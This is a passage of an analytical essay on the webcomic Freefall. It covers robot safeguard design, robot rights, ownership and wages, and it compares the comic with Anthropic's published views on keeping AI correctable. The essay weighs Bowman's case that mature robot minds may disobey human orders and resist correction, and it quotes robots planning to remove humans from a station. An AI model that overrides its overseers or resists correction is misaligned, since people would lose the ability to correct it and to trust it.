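Bowman's next argument is that "no one is smart enough to anticipate everything," as he tells Florence in strip 2538. In a thousand years, organic life might have become unrecognizable, or super-intelligent space hamsters might have taken over the galaxy. He is only partly joking, since the hamsters were a real project until one bit the director's finger. A fixed set of permitted thoughts would limit the brains to what their designers knew, even in situations the designers had never imagined, so he made the brains flexible.

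This is why he gave the safeguards a constant weight and let the weight of everything else grow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguards weigh 10 and a young mind's other considerations weigh 2. The safeguards then make up 83 percent of the total. If learning raises the other considerations to 40, their share falls to 20 percent.

The change also affects whether the mind can disobey. Suppose that the safeguards favour obeying and that the mind does whatever has more weight behind it. The young mind cannot disobey, because everything it has learned adds up to 2 and the safeguards alone come to 10. The mature mind can disobey, but only if more than 25 of its 40 points are against the order. At exactly 25, the remaining 15 join the 10 from the safeguards and produce a tie. A mature mind therefore still gives humans the benefit of the doubt, because it needs more than a bare majority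 of its own reasons to refuse them. As it keeps learning, the share it needs falls towards half.

Asimov had already treated his laws as competing pressures. In "Runaround", a robot circles a pool of selenium because a casually worded order and an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation balance each other. Bowman adds that the balance shifts over a lifetime.

His account does not easily explain how Florence responds to direct orders. He reminds her that she ignored the mayor, yet she tells Henri that she would chew off her fingers if he told her to. Perhaps a direct order adds a large weight of its own while it lasts. If so, Bowman's design lets the ordinary safeguards fade with experience but leaves the more dangerous form of control in place, since a stranger with the right words can still command a mature mind.

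### What the mind learns

Florence can learn bad lessons as easily as good ones. In strip 2144 she says that, after almost a month with Sam, her new neural connections must be "in the shape of a corkscrew" (transcript at Comicslate). The deviousness she learned from him helps her save the robots, but a month with a crueller captain might have taught her something worse. Bowman's design makes her upbringing and friends more important than her safeguards, but it can't determine who raises or befriends her.

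Helix has also learned from Sam, and for longer. When Florence asks how he can even think of breaking the law, he says Sam taught him that "blind obedience to the law could result in robots supporting a tyranny". Stoddard quotes the exchange and notes that a major storyline more than ten years later supports Sam's point. Sam's argument for conscience was sound, but he is also a thief who wanted an accomplice, so it was a convenient excuse for stealing too. Helix could not easily have told the difference.

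Thinking for oneself doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Blunt investigated Gardener in the Dark carefully, before Florence did, and concluded that it was a good thing. Other robots built desalination plants to clean up a river without waiting for orders. They had no orders because the whole area would soon be under water, but nobody had told them this, so their reasonable decision led to wasted work.

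Bowman built in some traits instead of leaving everything to learning. In strip 2540 he asks Florence whether she gets along with humans and understands their gestures. She says she likes humans and has very few problems understanding them. Bowman is delighted, because he had "repurposed" many of her mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to one's own actions and to the same actions in others, so that they respond to the human form. He then asks how she likes the look of other Bowman's wolves, and she admits that they're "kind of funny looking". One of Comicslate's translators compares this to dog domestication, in which people bred dogs to love humans more than they love other dogs.

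This is uncomfortably close to what the mayor did, since both of them installed a liking for humans without asking. Bowman could say that he built in Florence's affection before she existed and could object, and that she is still free to dislike particular humans, such as Kornada. The mayor's order overrode an opinion Florence already had and named the person she was to trust. Those differences are real, but they also make Bowman's influence harder to resist. Florence knew at once that the mayor had tampered with her, but she thought her fondness for humans was her own until Bowman explained it. That fondness has also made her own kind, of whom there are only fourteen, look odd to her.

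Bowman's right to make the decision is also questionable. His colleagues wanted safeguards that would always override everything else, and each was sure they knew which thoughts were right. In strip 2539, Bowman says that he encouraged their quarrel until time ran out, and that he, the monkey they had excluded, ended up deciding. Their certainty is a fair argument against letting any one of them fix the limits of thought forever, but it doesn't justify letting Bowman, who calls himself a sociopath, settle the matter alone.

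The comic raises this doubt in a quieter scene in strip 2742, which Comicslate transcribes. A colleague who has proposed making the robots independent asks Ishiguro whether he has any questions about safety. Ishiguro says the colleague would not have suggested it without believing it was safe. When the colleague asks, "What if I missed something?", Ishiguro replies that it would be like bankruptcy, and they would have to make human extinction profitable. Ishiguro trusts his colleague instead of checking the plan, much as Raibert relied on Ishiguro's approval of the safeguard program.

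In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the AI company Anthropic argues for keeping artificial minds correctable. Training is imperfect, so a model might have harmful values without knowing it, and humans cannot yet reliably check. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight for now. Claude may object or refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction. Anthropic accepts that this will lead to worse outcomes in cases where resisting would have been right. Under these rules, Florence could have protested against Gardener in the Dark and refused to help release it, but she could not have secretly changed the robots' profanity filter to block it.

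Bowman could reply that correction is only as good as the person doing it. Gardener in the Dark was a means of correcting robots, and Kornada, who wanted their savings, gained control of it. The word "legitimate" would rule him out in principle, but Clippy had no way to tell that his authority was false. Bowman could add that nobody can verify the values of a mayor or an executive either. He might find some support in Anthropic's constitution, which warns against training a model to value only conformity, because the model would have no other ethics to rely on if it stopped conforming.

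Bowman has a weaker answer on timing. Most of Jean's robots have not yet matured, so a flaw in what they are learning might appear only when hundreds of millions of them can already act on it. By then it would be late to start correcting them. Bowman also hoped that humans would take a generation or two to discover what his design allowed, which would have kept them from looking for such a flaw while they could still correct it.

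In practice he still accepts some human control. After seeing how unqualified most people are to give Florence orders, he edits her brain so that she has to obey fewer people. He also replaces the remote control that can put her to sleep with a more secure one that records who uses it. He says people become much more responsible when they know someone will hold them accountable.

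## On what grounds do the robots gain rights?

Bowman's changes leave Florence with fewer people to obey, but she still has an owner. A character objects to such ownership as early as strip 714, which probably ran in autumn 2002: "Intelligent beings should not be property!" Stoddard quotes the line as a possible starting point for the comic's interest in rights. Jean's law takes much longer to change, and meanwhile the robots look for gaps in it.

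### Out of the scrap yard

According to TV Tropes, some robots due for decommissioning discover that the scrap yard will sell a robot to itself at scrap value. The price is low because nobody else wants the robots. A robot in its prime can't buy itself this way, because owners send robots to the yard only when they have no more use for them.

Robots who have bought themselves still have no law of their own. In strips 1461 to 1463, which Comicslate transcribes, the robots are planning their own police force. Florence tells them they also need laws, courts, rights for the accused and legal counsel. She then worries that humans will let her species go extinct if they learn she helped create robot lawyers.

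Someone asks whether robots without owners would be free to look for new ones. The answer is "Unfortunately, yes," because robots who may make only approved decisions aren't free. John Stuart Mill took the opposite view in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that nobody can use freedom to sell himself into slavery, since the sale destroys the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The question is harder on Jean because a robot's makers may have built in its wish to serve.

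One objection is that human law doesn't provide for self-ownership. The reply is that the law often changes "to make legal what people are already doing", and the robots act on that basis. The mayor's assistant is later stunned to learn that some of his policemen are robots. When they arrest another robot, they tell it that it has the right to data integrity and the right to tech support, and that if it gives up the right to data integrity, they can use its memories against it. TV Tropes records this as a joke on the American police warning, but the right to data integrity also gives a robot some control over its own memories, which human owners had never offered.

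Doing something until it becomes legal works best when few people notice. Winston suggests that Florence file a homestead claim, since the worst that can happen is a refusal. She realizes that half a billion robots would see the precedent and file claims too, and answers, "Perhaps the worst that can happen is they'll say 'yes'." At the end of the meeting about the police, she had asked whether the robots should slow down and test their changes first, and they told her to let them know if she thought of a good test.

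### What the company, the mayor and the court decided

Max Post urged the mayor to calm the robots by granting them basic rights. She replied that this meant "liberating billions of credits worth of equipment" from Ecosystems Unlimited, the company that owned both the planet and its military hardware, and then changed the subject. Whatever she thought of robots, she could hardly free them while the company objected.

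The company changed its mind after the Gardener affair. The colleague who proposes independent robots to Ishiguro, the company's chief financial officer, is almost certainly Raibert. The colleague mentions "my report" in strip 2743, and TV Tropes describes Raibert puzzling over a report that millions of unexpected workers will cause a labour shortage. In strip 2741, transcribed by Comicslate, the two men agree that any deal to free the robots will let the company depreciate the existing ones at ten percent a year and recover their value in tax write-offs.

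Depreciation lets a company deduct the cost of an asset from its taxable profits over several years. For a robot worth 1,000 credits, the company could deduct 100 credits a year for ten years. At a tax rate of 20 percent, that would save it 200 credits in all, so ordinary deductions would return only a fifth of the robot's value. The rest would have to come from a richer colony. In the strip, happy colonists build, spend more and take out loans. Ishiguro wants his grandchildren to take money from the colonists' grandchildren, and his colleague can't tell whether he is more or less evil than other chief financial officers.

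These terms compensate the owner and give the robots nothing for their past work. Britain made a similar bargain in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of its empire and set aside £20 million for the slave owners but nothing for the people they had enslaved. The robots' terms may have been the only ones the company would accept, but they treat the robots' freedom as a loss for which the owner should be compensated.

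In Comicslate's transcript of strip 2970 (22 May 2017), the mayor tells Ishiguro over lunch that she had expected to fight him about freeing the company's robots. She had evidently come to support the idea herself. He says freeing them was the correct thing to do, because the robots are learning and will imitate humans: "We must behave the way we want them to behave." She wonders how long it will take them to learn that honest corporations and honest politicians are the exception. In Comicslate's *Freefall 3851*, a strip that probably ran around January 2023, the robots already count as citizens. Someone tells them that politicians have adapted quickly, perhaps because they can tax robots more as citizens than as inventory.

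The court did much less for the robots. According to TV Tropes, they were not legally people when Kornada tried to destroy their minds, so the court could not convict him of killing or trying to kill anyone. It convicted him of trying to enrich himself at his company's expense, and the judge took his money and sent him to the lowest job in a restaurant. There is good reason not to punish people under laws that didn't exist when they acted, but the only victim the court recognized was Ecosystems Unlimited, whose own carelessness had helped Kornada.

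### Who counts as a person?

The moral argument for freeing the robots is that they are persons, and nobody may own a person. Many ordinary colonists already treat them as persons. TV Tropes sums up their attitude as "If it's talking to me, it's a person." When Kornada declares that artificial minds have numbers, not names, a receptionist thinks, "When they bring in donuts, they have names."

Doughnuts are weak evidence of a mind, and Florence looks for something better. She gives robots a small logical puzzle. Those with conventional programming dismiss it as nonsense, while the locally built ones think about it seriously. Her test identifies flexible thinkers, but it can't show whether the others want or feel anything.

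Where the line falls matters because Jean has other clever machines. The computer on Sam's ship can argue and hold a grudge, and Sam owns the ship. Dvorak once built intelligent waffle irons that went feral and now attack parked ships to drain their power cells. If intelligence alone rules out ownership, nobody can own the ship's computer or the waffle irons. The locally built robots are an easier case, since their brains are modeled on living ones and mature in the same way, but the claim in strip 714 isn't limited to them.

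Stanley spends little time defending the principle that all rational beings need to be free and have rights. Stoddard observed in 2014 that the story takes this principle for granted, although some of its characters do not. Readers who agree with it will enjoy seeing the law come to recognize those rights. The comic offers sympathetic robots to anyone who sides with Kornada, but little argument against his position.

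### Wages, repairs and Ludwig von Mises

Other characters need a reason that appeals to their own interests, and strip 2432 gives them one. As Stoddard describes it, the case in the strip is that letting robots spend some of their earnings on their own maintenance works better than having the company manage all of it. A robot already knows which of its joints is grinding and whether the repair can wait, while a central office would have to find out. If human staff spent one minute a year on each of 450 million robots, the work would take 7.5 million hours, enough to occupy about 3,750 people full time. Florence puts the number of adult humans on Jean at twenty thousand, so nearly a fifth of them would be needed.

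Stoddard thought the strip "could have come straight from Ludwig von Mises", the Austrian economist. His later appreciation connects the whole story with Mises's 1920 essay "Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth". Stoddard takes from it the idea that nobody can do the computation needed to make every decision for a vast number of beings. Mises was more concerned with prices. He argued that if the state owns all the machinery, nobody buys or sells it, so planners have no prices from which to work out which use of a machine is worth most. His student Friedrich Hayek later stressed the knowledge scattered among individuals, which is closer to the robot and its grinding joint.

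Stoddard also finds an ethical argument in the comic, but he reads the story mainly as a case for free choice and free markets. The Libertarian Futurist Society looks for that outlook in the fiction it honours, so its Special Prometheus Award shows that libertarians recognized their own ideas in *Freefall* and liked how Stanley presented them. The award is not an independent judgement that the ideas are right. Stoddard was particularly pleased that the comic made its points in jokes instead of speeches.

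The economic argument justifies less freedom than he wants it to. An owner could give each robot a repair allowance, keep the rest of its earnings and still get most of the benefit. It also doesn't cover a robot that earns too little to pay for its upkeep. TV Tropes mentions one robot that Gardener in the Dark permanently harmed, to Florence's distress. If that robot can no longer work, only the moral argument gives anyone a reason to look after it.

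A later strip extends the economic case to human history. In Comicslate's *Freefall 3921* (2023), a character says that industrialization made slavery uneconomical, because someone who has spent millions on equipment wants workers who will take care of it. The character adds that real change requires getting "wallets involved". The history is doubtful, since most economic historians think slavery in the American South was still profitable just before the Civil War, and industrial mills had increased demand for the cotton that enslaved people grew. The political advice is sounder, since Ishiguro had made sure that freeing the robots would be profitable.

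The robots also make far more than anyone on Jean can use, a problem that wages can't solve. In Comicslate's *Freefall 2824* (2016), some of them have designed a city the size of San Diego, with universities, concert halls and light rail. They hope to attract only three or four hundred humans, because other robots are building cities too. At 400 residents each, a hundred such cities would need the planet's whole human population. Later, robots who admit they are better producers than consumers propose hiring humans to consume for them. If the robots' rights depended on the value of their work, this glut would put those rights at risk.

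### Who may still give orders?

Raibert had a more urgent reason to want independent robots, since he had seen how widely obedient ones could spread one fool's mistake. According to TV Tropes, Blunt adds the worse possibility that humans can get robots to commit crimes their programming forbids by ordering them to change their beliefs. For instance, a robot ordered to believe a building is empty could demolish it without meaning to hurt anyone inside.

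Someone who regards robots as appliances could accept this argument, so it doesn't establish that robots should have rights. The company could address Raibert's concern by keeping every robot and letting only a few trained people command them. Bowman did something like this for Florence, and she remained property.

The mayor's assistant plans for a temporary dictator and hopes to solve the problem with direct orders themselves. Raibert demanded a time delay and an auditor with a veto because he had ordered a delay to Gardener in the Dark and Kornada planned to release it anyway. A delay gives people time to spot a bad order, but the auditor must also be able to keep it from reaching the robots.

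The plan has a problem even before the dictator takes office. If only humans vote, about 40,000 people will set the terms of freedom for 450 million others. If robots also vote, anyone with authority over them could order them to vote a certain way.

Ishiguro's point about imitation is a better safety argument for actual rights. Robots who grow up as property may learn that the strong can own the weak, and the robots will soon be the stronger group on Jean. But he is guessing what they will learn from being free. About eight years after Florence asked for tests, he accepts independent robots on his colleague's word.

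### Robots who would work for nothing

A free robot can still give away its freedom in private. After hearing that Winston can neither give Florence direct orders nor change her settings, the police chief advises her to keep it that way "for now", because couples like them often grant too much access too early. He is himself in a relationship with Eleanor, an artificial mind linked to his senses. His advice assumes that Florence might one day choose to let Winston change her settings. That could be an act of trust, but if Winston then changed whether she wanted to withdraw permission, her continued consent would not show that she had freely given it. The chief also warns that the law forbids some intimacy between a human and a non-human mammal that it would allow if Florence were fully mechanical, so the answer to a question about her mind still depends on her body.

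Pay raises a similar difficulty. In strip 3852, robots from a bomb factory want to move to a space station where humans are in danger. Saving humans is the highest achievement they can imagine, so they offer to work for free. Someone, apparently Sam, points out that the station charges for electricity and living space. The robots then ask for the lowest wage that will let them survive and serve.

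He tells them to ask for as much as they can get. The station's manager, Mr. De Morel, has deliberately put humans in danger because he knew robots would come to help and work cheaply. The background is a wage dispute. In Comicslate's *Freefall 3721* (2022), Sam explains that De Morel wants as few workers as possible for as little pay as possible, while Mr. Hillman wants enough well-paid workers to allow for time off.

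If the station needs twenty workers at 50,000 credits a year each, De Morel can save a million credits a year by frightening robots into working for free. If they insist on full pay, the danger saves him nothing in wages. Robots who accept less would therefore encourage other employers to endanger people too. The robots agree to "shoulder the burden of superior pay" for the safety of future humans.

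This clever solution gets the robots a fair wage, but they accept the money because it protects humans, not because they think their work entitles them to it. An employer who persuaded them that low wages would save lives could presumably get them to work for free again.

Owning their own labour also doesn't make the robots equal to the person hiring them. Comicslate's *Freefall 3931* illustrates this with two people dividing some goods. If they have equal power, one makes two piles and the other chooses, but if one is stronger, that person does both. The strips go on to explain that workers formed unions to correct this imbalance. Libertarians can accept a voluntary union, but these strips, which appeared six years after the award, focus more on bargaining power than Stoddard's account of Chapter One does.

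The bomb-factory robots next consider making the station safe by removing all the humans and running it themselves. Their adviser asks one of them how it would feel if humans kept it somewhere safe, met its every need and never let it contribute to society. The robot says that it would be very unhappy and have no reason to exist, and concludes, "To keep humans healthy, we must allow them to endanger themselves!"
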